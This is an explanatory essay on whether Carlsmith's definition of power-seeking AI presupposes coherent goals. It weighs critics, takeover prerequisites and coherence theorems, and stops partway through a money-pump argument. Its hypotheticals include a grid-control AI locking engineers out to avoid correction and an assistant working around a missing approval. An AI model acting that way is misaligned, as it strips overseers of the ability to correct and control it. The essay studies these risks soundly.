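# Does defining dangerous AI by planning toward objectives presuppose coherent goals?

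## What is the definition, and what do critics say it assumes?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its long-term potential. One of the most discussed arguments for taking this possibility seriously is that people may build capable systems whose objectives differ from what the designers intended. Because power helps with almost any objective, these systems may try to gain and keep power over people. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published an early version of this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published another in 2012.

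In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the argument for this risk in six explicit premises. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and both defenders and critics now often start from his formulation, which concerns systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives. Several critics reply that defining dangerous systems this way already assumes stable, coherent goals, and that nobody has shown that advanced AI will have them. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the definition's exact wording and on what "coherent" means.

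### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith considers the period up to 2070 and makes each premise conditional on the ones before it.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith calls these APS systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build ones that would do so and yet look attractive enough to deploy.
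4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended ways and with great impact. Carlsmith's yardstick is more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, taken together, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith also gives each premise a rough probability. Together these came to about 5 per cent in 2021 and more than 10 per cent after a 2022 revision. The power-seeking in the third and fourth premises has to come from problems with the systems' objectives. He calls such behaviour "misaligned" and distinguishes it from ordinary failure. An employee who gives a bad presentation has failed, whereas one who steals from the company is competently doing something the company does not want.

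The three properties in the first premise determine which systems the argument covers. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. Carlsmith sets this bar fairly low, since he does not require human-level ability at every task and allows the system to consist of many smaller ones working together. Strategic awareness means that the models a system uses for planning are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if people tried to turn it off, and would use that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, lacks this property because it models only the game of Go.

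The disputed property is agentic planning. Carlsmith says a system has it if it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", and does this "on the basis of models of the world". An objective here is whatever criterion the system uses to rank the outcomes of its plans.

Carlsmith includes planning to pick out the kind of thinking to which arguments about the usefulness of power apply. More fuel would help a forest fire spread, but nobody expects the fire to seek it out. A planning system, however, predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the action whose predicted result scores best. If it predicts that extra computing power would lead to a better-scoring result, that prediction helps cause it to acquire computing power. Without planning, the usefulness of power would explain nothing about what the system does. Carlsmith prefers the word "planning" to "agency" alone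 for a related reason, which is that people readily describe a microwave as "trying" to warm food but would hardly say it plans to.

Carlsmith's model cases are people who plan a trip from New York to San Francisco and then take it, work out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cut it down, or design a component of a particle collider. Each person uses a picture of how actions lead to outcomes to select actions whose outcomes rate highly. Carlsmith recognizes that people dispute whether human brains really work like this, but he counts a system as an agentic planner if its behaviour is close enough to this pattern for an observer to predict it on that basis.

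MuZero, a DeepMind program, qualifies under this test because it learns a model of a game, such as chess or an Atari video game, and uses that model to plan its moves. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not qualify, since nothing in them resembles choosing an action based on a model of its results. Merely writing out a plan does not qualify a system either. A language model that completes the phrase "here is an excellent business plan" has produced a plan without selecting its output to bring anything about. Carlsmith left some cases open, including GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, because its outputs alone were not enough to tell whether anything like planning went on inside. In a later essay, the second of a series on how to solve the alignment problem, Carlsmith judges that existing AI agents already plan and act on their plans, at least in weak forms.

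MuZero's place on the list shows that even a program with no objective beyond the end of a chess game can meet the planning condition. MuZero is still not an APS system, because it has no knowledge of people or of power over them, and in Carlsmith's account the danger comes from the combination of conditions.

Carlsmith links planning to power-seeking through a hypothesis he calls instrumental convergence. It concerns an APS system that is "less-than-fully aligned", meaning that it would show misaligned behaviour on some physically possible input. If the system produces some of this behaviour by planning, with strategic awareness, toward faulty objectives, then as a general default, Carlsmith writes, "we should expect it to be less-than-fully PS-aligned, too". PS stands for power-seeking, so he expects such a system to seek power in misaligned ways on some physically possible input.

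Carlsmith offers this as an empirical claim with possible exceptions. For example, an AI that runs an electrical grid might wrongly plan to send electricity to town A and never to town B, without ever considering hacking into more computers or resisting the engineers who try to remove it. It would do harm, but people could stop it. Perhaps training could reliably produce systems that never consider such options. Carlsmith doubts that this would be easy, because the system would have to keep ignoring options that its own model of the world includes.

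### The objection

Critics have put their case in several ways. Its most demanding form is a dilemma about the word "objectives":

1. The reason for expecting an APS system to seek power is that power would advance its objectives.
2. This reason is a dependable guide to behaviour only if the objectives are coherent. They have to fit together, stay the same from one situation to the next, govern later actions as well as present choices, and concern results in the world. A system whose objectives lack these features may push toward a result in many situations and still pass over a good opportunity to secure that result by gaining power.
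3. "In pursuit of objectives" has a thin reading, on which any criterion for ranking plans will do, and a thick reading, on which the objectives must be coherent.
4. On the thin reading, it is plausible that people will build APS systems, but by step 2 little follows about whether the systems will seek power.
5. On the thick reading, the inference to power-seeking is much stronger. But the first two premises of the risk argument now amount to a forecast that people will build systems with coherent goals, and the usual reasons for expecting planners do not support that forecast.
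6. So the risk argument either stops short of power-seeking or presupposes coherent goals.

Carlsmith himself names the step from planning to power as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead, and warns that a reasoner could conflate weaker and stronger versions of the concepts at different points. A defender can reply at step 2 by showing that modest coherence is enough, or at step 5 by showing that training or competition will produce coherence even if nobody wants it.

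Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) focuses on step 2. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-run effects of AI, grants that utility maximisation quickly leads to an interest in controlling everything. A utility maximiser always does what scores highest on a particular scale of value, given its beliefs, and any resource might help it raise the score. She denies that looser kinds of goal-directedness have the same consequence, because a system can tend to bring about a result without taking every effective opportunity to do so. She calls such systems pseudo-agents and arranges them on a rough spectrum. At one end is a thermostat, further along is a thermostat that also controls the windows intelligently, and at the far end is a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees.

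One of Grace's examples is a house-tidying machine made of a vast number of if-then rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would tidy reliably and would have no tendency to become more coherent. But it does not plan, so Carlsmith's definition already excludes it. (It would count if its rules added up to something that an observer could predict as planning, since Carlsmith points out that all complex thinking consists of simpler steps.) Her example of a system that works to make Walmart profitable is harder for Carlsmith to answer. It makes strategic plans and forecasts how the business will develop, yet it never builds nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers gave it a different pattern of behaviour. This system plans in pursuit of an objective but does not seek power, so Carlsmith needs a reason to think that such systems will be rare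 or unstable. Grace offers the example as a possibility, without evidence that the pattern would hold in a system far more capable than people. She also concedes that humans are pseudo-agents too, and that they are already enough like utility maximisers to be alarming.

On step 5, Carlsmith's main reason for expecting AI systems that plan is that planning is useful. Tasks such as selling products and running experiments go better when a system can predict the results of its actions and choose accordingly. That is a good reason to expect systems that plan while they work on such tasks, but Grace doubts that it is a reason to expect anything like full utility maximisation. If strong maximisers are hard to use without damage, customers will prefer something milder, much as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

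Theorists have also offered coherence arguments, which hold that an agent that does not behave as a utility maximiser leaves itself open to manipulation, so sufficiently advanced systems will behave as maximisers. According to a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), Adam Bales and Elliott Thornley have each disputed this, partly because avoiding manipulation is less closely tied to maximising utility than simple versions of the arguments suppose. The survey adds that instrumental convergence relies on AI systems having goals of some kind, an assumption it suggests may deserve more scrutiny. It treats Carlsmith's question of whether AI systems will be agentic planners as "roughly equivalent" to the question of whether they will have goals. Whether the definition presupposes goals therefore depends on how close that equivalence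 is.

Other critics come from machine learning. Shard theorists, including Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, hold that training gives a system many separate influences on its decisions, each active in contexts like those in which training reinforced it. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has argued that more intelligent systems tend to behave less coherently, so failures of advanced AI may look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

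The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that many arguments assume agents that optimise goals. He says this may not be obvious, but sets the matter aside to raise a different objection. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to run together. The weakest is that power would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The strongest, which he thinks the risk argument needs, is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the welfare of others and the rule of law.

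A person who wants money and also cares about the law may have consistent preferences, so the difficulty Thorstad raises would remain even if every advanced AI had coherent goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) fairly describes Thorstad's arguments, like those of the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, as mainly negative. They show that the claim of convergent power-seeking lacks support, but not that it is false. Carlsmith has accepted part of the criticism. In the discussion under his essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, he calls the report's treatment of instrumental convergence "one of the weakest parts". His later work weighs an AI's incentive to seek power against its other motives, including its inhibitions about what it would have to do to get power.

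### Four meanings of "coherent goals"

In step 2 of the objection, one word covers four different requirements, and critics do not all mean the same one. To distinguish them, suppose a small company uses an AI assistant to book travel for its staff.

The assistant has *preference coherence* if its preferences fit together well enough for an observer to describe it as maximising expected utility. This means the observer can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the assistant always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. If the assistant prefers a cheap flight to an early one, an early flight to a direct one, and a direct flight to a cheap one, no set of numbers fits its preferences, because the utility of the cheap flight would have to be greater than itself. Grace's contrast between utility maximisers and pseudo-agents is mostly about this sense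 of coherence, and so are the coherence arguments that Bales and Thornley dispute.

*Constancy* means having the same goals across situations and over time. The assistant's preferences might contain no circles on any given day and still change from one day to the next. On Monday it books a trip to Leeds and does all it can to save money. On Thursday a colleague asks for the same trip in slightly different words, and the assistant spends freely on the traveller's comfort. Each booking makes sense alone, but no single goal explains both. Shard theorists expect something like this from learned values in general, though they would add that the changes depend on context in a regular way.

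A third assistant may have the same goal all week and still fail to achieve it. On Monday it decides to hold a refundable ticket and swap it for a cheaper one when a sale opens on Friday. On Friday it is busy with hotel bookings and misses the sale. It lacks *execution coherence*, which means following through later on a plan chosen now. Carlsmith lists enough of it among the conditions for the kind of power-seeking that worries him, and compares the failure to resolving to go to the gym every day and then not going. A large bid for power would take many steps, so execution coherence matters to anyone who thinks AI systems will fail to follow through on their plans.

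Finally, the assistant may be *outcome-directed*, meaning that it aims at a result in the world, such as the traveller reaching the meeting on time. A rule-following assistant instead gets approval for any fare above 500 pounds and never books a connection of less than an hour. The two behave alike until the manager who approves expensive fares falls ill. The rule-following assistant then requests approval, waits, and lets the traveller miss the meeting, while the outcome-directed one has a reason to look for a way around the missing approval. Carlsmith requires outcome-direction only in some part of a system's motives, because a system that aims at no result has no reason to seek power for its usefulness. The rule-following assistant could rank its options without cycles, keep the same rules all year and carry out every step of every booking, and still have no use for more authority than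 its rules require.

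## Does the definition need coherent goals, or only the argument built on it?

Carlsmith tried to keep strong assumptions about goals out of the 2021 report. He says he wants to avoid relying on models of "utility function maximization" and related ideas, and after defining agentic planning, he lists ten things he does not assume about systems that do it. So he intends the thin reading of "objectives" in the definition. It is less clear that he can keep to this reading when he argues that such systems will seek power.

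### What Carlsmith does not assume

Some of the ten disclaimers concern the objective itself. The system need not contain an explicit objective function, as in a formal optimisation problem, and describing it as maximising expected utility need not be helpful. Its objectives may be complicated or short-term, may not fit a tidy set of "intrinsic values", and may change with circumstances.

Under other disclaimers, a system can meet the definition even if it plans only in some circumstances, has no objective until somebody gives it a task, or plans only to choose a single action. It can also qualify if it can only answer questions, or if it plans only how to divide up its own computing effort. It need not be easy to tell whether a system is planning.

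The planner may also consist of parts that do not plan. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's strategic work with several programs. One generates plans, another predicts how each plan would affect earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find it legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. The combination is trying to raise earnings within the law, though none of the programs is doing so individually.

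These disclaimers remove two of the four senses of coherence from the definition. The travel assistant that saves money on Monday and spends freely on Thursday lacks constancy, but it is an agentic planner on both days. An assistant with circular preferences can also qualify, as long as it chooses among its available options by their predicted results. The definition still requires some execution coherence, because the system has to carry out its plans, but a one-action plan requires very little. It still fully requires outcome-direction, although the outcome can be as limited as winning a game of chess.

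The test for whether a system plans is also permissive. If the system's behaviour is "close enough" to planning that an observer can predict it on that basis, Carlsmith writes as though the system really does use models to choose plans, because any remaining difference would not change what the observer should expect.

In a footnote, Carlsmith addresses a worry about this standard. Much of what people do may be closer to a reflex, like pulling a hand away from a hot stove, than to planning a trip, and animals seem to act largely on instinct or simple heuristics. Carlsmith grants this but doubts that the contrast is sharp, because complex thinking is itself built from simple steps. He thinks behavior can resemble planning to different degrees and along several dimensions, including how sophisticated and flexible the models and plans are.

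This is a good reply to the argument that a system made of learned rules cannot be a planner. But "close enough" has to mean close enough for some particular prediction. After watching the travel assistant book a thousand trips, an observer can probably predict the next booking by treating the assistant as a planner whose goal is cheap fares. The same description may not predict what the assistant will do when it comes across its manager's password, and the risk argument concerns predictions of this second kind.

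### The prediction about power

The argument about power depends on a general prediction, which Carlsmith spells out later in the report. Take any circumstance, C, and suppose that:

- in C, the system would be planning in pursuit of problematic objectives;
- seeking power in C would promote those objectives; and
- the models that the system plans with put it in a position to recognise this.

Then, by default, we should expect the system to seek power in C.

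The first condition refers to whatever objectives the system has in C. The prediction still applies if the system wants something else on another day or in another conversation, so it does not presuppose constancy across situations. It does assume that the criterion the system uses to rank its ordinary plans also covers plans for gaining power. Otherwise, the system could be planning for a bad objective, power could serve that objective, and the system could know enough to see this, yet it might never evaluate seeking power as one of its options. Grace makes the general point that consistently applying one evaluation to everything is part of utility maximisation, "not a law of physical systems".

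Carlsmith's example of an electrical grid whose AI wrongly sends power only to town A shows how much depends on this. Suppose the fault appears during a twelve-hour storm, and the system then ranks its plans by how many hours of electricity town A gets. After two hours, the engineers will notice that town B is dark and try to take back the controls and ration the supply, which would give town A power for half of the remaining ten hours. If the system lets them do this, town A gets seven hours of power. If it locks them out first, town A gets twelve.

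On a weak reading of "planning in pursuit of objectives", the system plans over the settings of switches and power lines. It predicts demand, works out which lines will fail, and picks the settings that keep town A supplied. An observer who knows its criterion can predict these settings very well. The system may even use its knowledge of people in its plans, for instance by hurrying to charge town A's batteries before the engineers step in. But it never scores the option of locking the engineers out, and they get their controls back.

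On a strong reading, the system applies the same criterion to every option that its model of the world covers. If locking the engineers out scores twelve and giving way scores seven, it locks them out. All three of Carlsmith's conditions hold on both readings, but only the strong reading implies that the system will lock the engineers out.

The strong reading adds a much weaker requirement than full utility maximisation. The system need not care about town A after the storm, and its other preferences may be inconsistent. For one evening, it has to rank switch settings and lock-outs on a single scale and follow through on a few steps. Showing that advanced AI will not have consistent preferences over all possible outcomes therefore does not by itself show that this prediction fails. But the requirement still goes beyond the definition, and Carlsmith needs some reason to think that planners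 will meet it.

Strong coherence would not guarantee power-seeking either. Suppose the grid system does consider locking the engineers out, but its criterion subtracts a hundred points for taking unauthorised control. The lock-out now scores minus 88, so the system does not lock them out. Its preferences are perfectly coherent, though its objective for town B is still faulty. Carlsmith allows for such systems and thinks the line between never considering a plan and always scoring it badly is blurry. He thinks building such systems is probably about as hard as giving AI systems good objectives in general.

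Carlsmith sees some hope that real systems will be like the grid on the weak reading, because training will presumably select strongly against any power-seeking that the trainers can observe, and may also discourage thinking about it. But combining such habits with an accurate picture of what power would do feels to him like "a delicate dance".

Carlsmith discusses a human parallel that he credits to Ben Garfinkel, one of the report's reviewers. Most people hardly ever consider plans that involve murder, perhaps because their upbringing reinforced the rule against it so successfully. If so, a capable planner can ignore a whole class of plans that its world model easily covers. Carlsmith instead argues that people don't spend thought on murder because it usually wouldn't promote their objectives, since they object to it for its own sake and have many other reasons to avoid it. He expects someone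 whose objectives it would promote, perhaps a sociopath in a lawless place, to consider it much more often. The two explanations differ only in such unusual cases, where Carlsmith offers an expectation without evidence, so the parallel doesn't settle which is right.

Carlsmith has a better argument from human behaviour in his reply to the objection that most humans do not seem hungry for power. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the effort is too great for the likely return, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Carlsmith models agentic planning on humans, and Grace counts humans as pseudo-agents, so their behaviour suggests that a planner can fall well short of utility maximisation and still take power when doing so is easy. The example is weaker evidence about the grid system, because people in the example have been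 told about the cheque and break no rule by cashing it, whereas the grid system would have to think of locking the engineers out by itself, after training that discouraged such behaviour.

Carlsmith writes that he tried to build something like the validity of these predictions into his definitions of agentic planning and strategic awareness, and he acknowledges that the predictions may not be warranted for sufficiently loose versions of the two concepts. This is in some tension with his own example of the grid AI, which he describes as an APS system even though it never considers seeking power. The two are consistent if the predictions hold only by default and the grid AI is an exception. But if the default were so strong that satisfying the definition made power-seeking very likely, then predicting that people will build APS systems would already mean predicting most of what the critics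 dispute.

The conflation he warns about is easy to make. He counts self-driving cars as agentic planners, though not as strategically aware ones. Someone might accept that people will build APS systems while picturing a much-improved self-driving car with a better grasp of human affairs, then accept that APS systems seek power by default while picturing a ruthless political strategist. Each judgement could be reasonable on its own, but together they support the conclusion only if one kind of system fits both pictures.

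### How much goal-directedness is enough?

Grace makes a related objection to a more general version of the risk argument, whose proponents expect several pressures to make AI systems goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are commercially valuable, training may produce them by accident, and systems with some goals may reshape themselves to pursue those goals more consistently. Grace observes that each pressure has a finite strength, and that how fast it would change a given system is an empirical question. So is how much goal-directedness a system needs before it can cause a disaster. If a utility maximiser would cause one and a rock would not, the threshold lies somewhere between them. Nobody has measured the strength of the pressures or the threshold, so nobody can say that the pressures will push AI systems past it within a particular time.

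The problem gets worse if the pressures favour different kinds of goal-directedness. One reason to think they do is Grace's point that customers may prefer something milder than a maximiser. Grace and Carlsmith both worry that the same word is used for all of these kinds.

In 2022, Grace also described how the world might look if her point is right. Most demand would be for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn inputs into outputs without trying to bring anything about, and companies could easily build AI of this kind. A few systems would be at least as agentic as people, but they would make up a small part of the economy. The part about demand has held up poorly. In 2025, Carlsmith wrote that AI companies' core aims include good assistants and employees that carry out complicated projects on their own. But this demand shows only that there is considerable commercial pressure to build goal-directed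 AI, not how goal-directed a system must be to be dangerous.

The alignment researchers Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, try to do without the notion of coherence altogether. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) They call a system goal-directed if it achieves some objective fairly reliably, whatever goes on inside it, and they argue that such systems become more dangerous as the objectives become harder. Their argument has three steps:

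1. People will want AI to achieve harder and harder objectives. Some objectives, such as preventing all diseases, are hard in themselves. Others become harder through competition. If one party uses AI to place its election advertisements, its opponents need to win against a party that has that AI.
2. If all of humanity is currently unable to achieve an objective, any system that achieves it reliably must find new routes to it. This is close to being true by definition.
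3. Most new routes to a very hard objective include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. A safe route may exist, but nobody yet knows how to keep a highly capable system on it.

The second step excludes Grace's house-tidying machine, which follows fixed rules and would never cure a new disease. It also makes it less important whether a system's preferences fit together, since a system can be dangerous because of what it can achieve. The third step is much more open to doubt. Finding a new treatment may require new chemistry but not control over anybody. Even if most conceivable routes involve gaining control, we could infer little from that about which route a trained system would follow. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith credits Garfinkel with a relevant comparison. Most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, but nobody concludes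 that the car in front of them will not work, because its builders did not pick the arrangement at random. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether AI developers can exert that kind of control over their systems.

Jenner and Treutlein therefore move Grace's bar but don't estimate where it now lies. They say it depends on how difficult the objectives people give to AI will be, and they think some of these, such as preventing everyone else from building a destructive AI, are difficult enough to be catastrophic by default. They concede that this rests on intuition and that disagreement about it may be an important crux. They also ask whether humanity will ever reach a safe state, whereas Grace doubts that anyone can predict a disaster within a particular time, so both could be right.

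### An argument without agency

In a 2021 footnote, Carlsmith himself sketched a version of the argument that does not mention agency, planning or objectives, and thanked the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for discussion. Suppose a system's behaviour promotes a certain type of outcome, X, in a wide range of complex circumstances. If we should expect this behaviour to carry over to circumstance C, and seeking power in C would promote X, then we should expect the system to seek power in C.

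An experiment by OpenAI, which Carlsmith describes in the same part of the report, gives some idea of how this could happen. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and gave neither team a direct reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place to keep the seekers out of their room. The seekers then learned to use a ramp to get in, so the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside. Carlsmith says it is not clear how much planning these AIs did. But they gained control of useful resources because doing so increased their reward.

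But nobody at OpenAI was trying to discourage the AIs from taking the ramps, whereas the developers of a commercial AI would try to discourage it from taking power. Carlsmith identifies this difference as the weakness of the version without agency. That version depends mostly on the assumption that the behaviour will carry over to C, which he finds plausible for a system trained across a broad enough range of circumstances. But the argument is weaker if training rewarded the system for producing X without visible power-seeking, because the system may then carry over the habit of producing X by permitted means.

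Dropping the word "agency" also makes the prediction depend on constancy again. The planning version starts from whatever objectives the system has in C, while the version without agency needs a tendency shown in training to persist in a situation the system may never have met. A critic who thinks AI behaviour varies a good deal with context therefore has a stronger case against this version than against the original. Carlsmith suspects the argument is strongest when it relies on the expectation that AI systems will develop something like agentic planning.

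### Prerequisites for a takeover

Carlsmith's later essays state separately several things that the 2021 definition and prediction ran together. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* takes the extreme case of an AI that tries to take over the world, and lists what has to be true of that AI if the attempt is to make sense from its own point of view. The conditions in the first group, the "agential prerequisites", concern its ability to plan and act. The conditions in the second, the "goal-content prerequisites", concern its motives. His 2025 essay keeps the same six conditions under slightly different names and applies them to smaller grabs for power as well. Set against the four senses of coherence, they look like this:

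| Prerequisite | What it requires of the AI | Sense of coherence involved |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic planning capability | It can search over plans, choose among them by some criteria and execute them | None of the four |
| Planning-driven behaviour | Its planning actually produces the behaviour in question | None of the four |
| Adequate execution coherence | Its later behaviour carries out the plan it chooses now | Execution coherence |
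| Takeover-inclusive search | It considers a plan for taking over | None of the four |
| Consequentialism | Some part of its motives concerns results in the world | Outcome-directed |
| Adequate temporal horizon | It cares about results far enough ahead for power to be worth having | None of the four |

The listed conditions do not include constancy. Planning has to drive the AI's behaviour only in the case at hand, so an AI that acts from habit most of the time could still satisfy that condition. But a takeover would probably take more than a day, and an AI that stopped wanting the result halfway through would abandon the plan. Carlsmith's condition of execution coherence rules this out. The argument therefore needs constancy for as long as the plan lasts, and Carlsmith's 2025 summary of the conditions requires planning to "coherently" drive the AI's behaviour.

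The 2021 definition doesn't require preference coherence either, although something like it enters with a third group of conditions, about whether the AI's incentives favour seeking power overall. Carlsmith analyses these conditions by assuming that the AI makes decisions by roughly weighing the value of each result by its probability, which he admits in 2024 is far from obviously right. In a footnote to the 2025 essay, he says he does not assume a strict expected-value reasoner or a consistent utility function. He does assume that the AI gives more weight to likelier outcomes, and he thinks the analysis works best if the AI's attitudes to the different parts of a plan are fairly independent. These assumptions require considerably less than preference coherence, but more than the 2021 definition does.

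The condition on outcomes is also easier to satisfy than the name "consequentialism" suggests, because the AI need not value results in the world for their own sake. Carlsmith's example is an AI that wants to act as an ideal, purely hypothetical judge would approve. The judge's approval is not an event in the world, but if the judge would approve of bringing about a certain result, the AI has a reason to bring it about, and power may help. Similarly, if one of the rule-following travel assistant's rules is to do whatever the manager would want, and the manager would want the traveller at the meeting, the assistant has an outcome to pursue.

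Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents have weak forms of planning, execution coherence and consequentialism. He finds it harder to assess the other two conditions, which are the temporal horizon and whether an AI's search includes plans for gaining power. The grid system does not meet the last condition on the weak reading.

Carlsmith argued in 2024 that advanced AI will meet this last condition. An AI will consider taking over if it is smart enough to understand how it could do so and what it would gain, and if its search over plans is inclusive enough. He thinks such a search is the default for effective planners that are smarter than people. Grace's Walmart system is a counterexample to the idea that inclusive search comes with good planning, since it makes strategic plans within a pattern of behaviour that leaves out certain options. Carlsmith's answer depends on why it leaves them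 out. Someone fetching a coffee does not consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, but would reject the plan at once if they did. In such cases the plan is missing because it is bad by the planner's own standards, so the outcome is the same as if the planner had considered it. Other planners would choose the missing plan if it ever came to mind. Carlsmith compares them to a sociopath without guilt who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour, although it would be very profitable. He regards this as a mistake by the planner's own standards, and he is wary of a safety case that relies on a superintelligent AI repeatedly making it.

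That worry is strongest for the most capable systems, which would have the most opportunities to notice what they had missed. It is weaker for systems that are only somewhat better than people at a few powerful tasks, which the 2021 definition also includes. Carlsmith suggests in both essays that if developers could edit or filter which plans an AI considers, they might be able to remove plans for gaining power. He also thinks people can probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from AI systems that lack one or more of the prerequisites, for example because planning does not coherently drive their behaviour. If he is right, the usefulness of AI is a weaker reason to expect all six conditions together than to expect planning alone.

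## Do capable agents have to become coherent?

On the weak reading, the grid system plans well but leaves some of its options unranked. If capable systems could not stay like that for long, coherence would come with capability, and Carlsmith's definition would not presuppose anything doubtful. There are two well-known arguments that they could not. The first is that an agent with inconsistent preferences loses out when others trade with it. The second is that training and reflection may favour systems that want things consistently.

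### The money pump

The travel assistant with circular preferences prefers a cheap flight (A) to an early one (B), an early flight to a direct one (C), and a direct flight to a cheap one. Suppose it holds ticket C and would pay up to £5 for any swap it regards as an improvement. A dealer charges £1 a swap.

1. The dealer offers B in exchange for C. The assistant pays £1 and now holds B.
2. The dealer offers A in exchange for B. The assistant pays £1 and now holds A.
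3. The dealer offers C in exchange for A. The assistant pays £1 and now holds C.

The assistant has the ticket it started with and £3 less. After a hundred rounds it has lost £300, although it regarded every swap as an improvement. Philosophers call this a money pump. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the same example with pizza toppings and a one-penny fee.

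A dealer could also exploit an assistant whose preferences change over time. If it prefers cheap tickets every Monday and comfortable ones every Thursday, the dealer can sell it a swap on each of those days and take £2 a week.

The circular assistant loses its £3 only because it considers each offer on its own. Suppose it knows that the dealer will make these three offers and will leave if it refuses one. It can work out that if it ever holds A, it will swap A for C. Accepting the second offer would therefore mean ending up with C and paying £3 in all, and it would rather keep B having paid £1. So it accepts the first offer and refuses the second. Philosophers have therefore designed more elaborate money pumps for agents that know every offer in advance.

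Writers on AI risk have drawn a general argument from such cases. It uses the idea of a dominated strategy, which is one that does worse than some other available strategy in a respect the agent cares about, and better in no respect. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. According to certain theorems, an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless an observer can represent it as maximising expected utility.
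2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So an observer will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

If this argument succeeded, it would show that capable agents have coherent preferences. Money pumps like the Monday and Thursday one might add some pressure on agents to keep their preferences constant. Neither would show that an agent carries out its plans.

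### What the theorems prove

The best-known theorem comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. They proved that an observer can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness.* For any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
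- *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence.* If it strictly prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a gamble between X and some third lottery Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- *Continuity.* If it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

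For example, suppose an assistant satisfies the axioms and assigns utilities of 10 to a direct flight, 6 to an early one and 0 to a cheap one. It will choose the early flight over an even chance of the direct or the cheap one, whose expected utility is 5. But it will give up the early flight for a 70 per cent chance of the direct one and a 30 per cent chance of the cheap one, whose expected utility is 7.

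The theorem shows what follows if an agent satisfies the axioms. It doesn't involve dealers, fees or dominated strategies, and it gives no reason to expect that a clever agent will satisfy the axioms. Thornley examines the other results that people have cited as coherence theorems and finds a similar gap in each.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it does not support step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Agents that satisfy the four axioms are exactly those that an observer can represent as maximising expected utility | The axioms are premises, and dominated strategies do not come into it |
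| Savage's theorem | A similar result, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | As above |
| Dutch book arguments | A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions have the same structure as probabilities | It concerns beliefs only |
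| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids strict domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule out no circumstance | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to step 1 because it concerns dominated strategies. But it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, so it does not apply to the assistant with circular preferences.

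Defenders of step 1 therefore have to support the axioms with money pumps. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to do this in a 2022 book, using a separate pump for each axiom. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so if the case for completeness fails, Gustafsson's case for the other three axioms fails too.

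### Preferences with gaps

An agent that has to choose between two options will choose one, but Thornley argues that this doesn't make its preferences complete, because having no preference is not always indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent it. If the egg and the album had equal utility, the dollar would break the tie, and if they had unequal utility, the person would have had a preference to begin with.

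The money pump for completeness is meant to exploit the gap. The agent can take the egg now, or it can go on to a second choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Because it does not prefer the egg to the album, it may go on. Because it does not prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, it may then pick the egg minus a dollar, which leaves it a dollar worse off than if it had taken the egg at the start.

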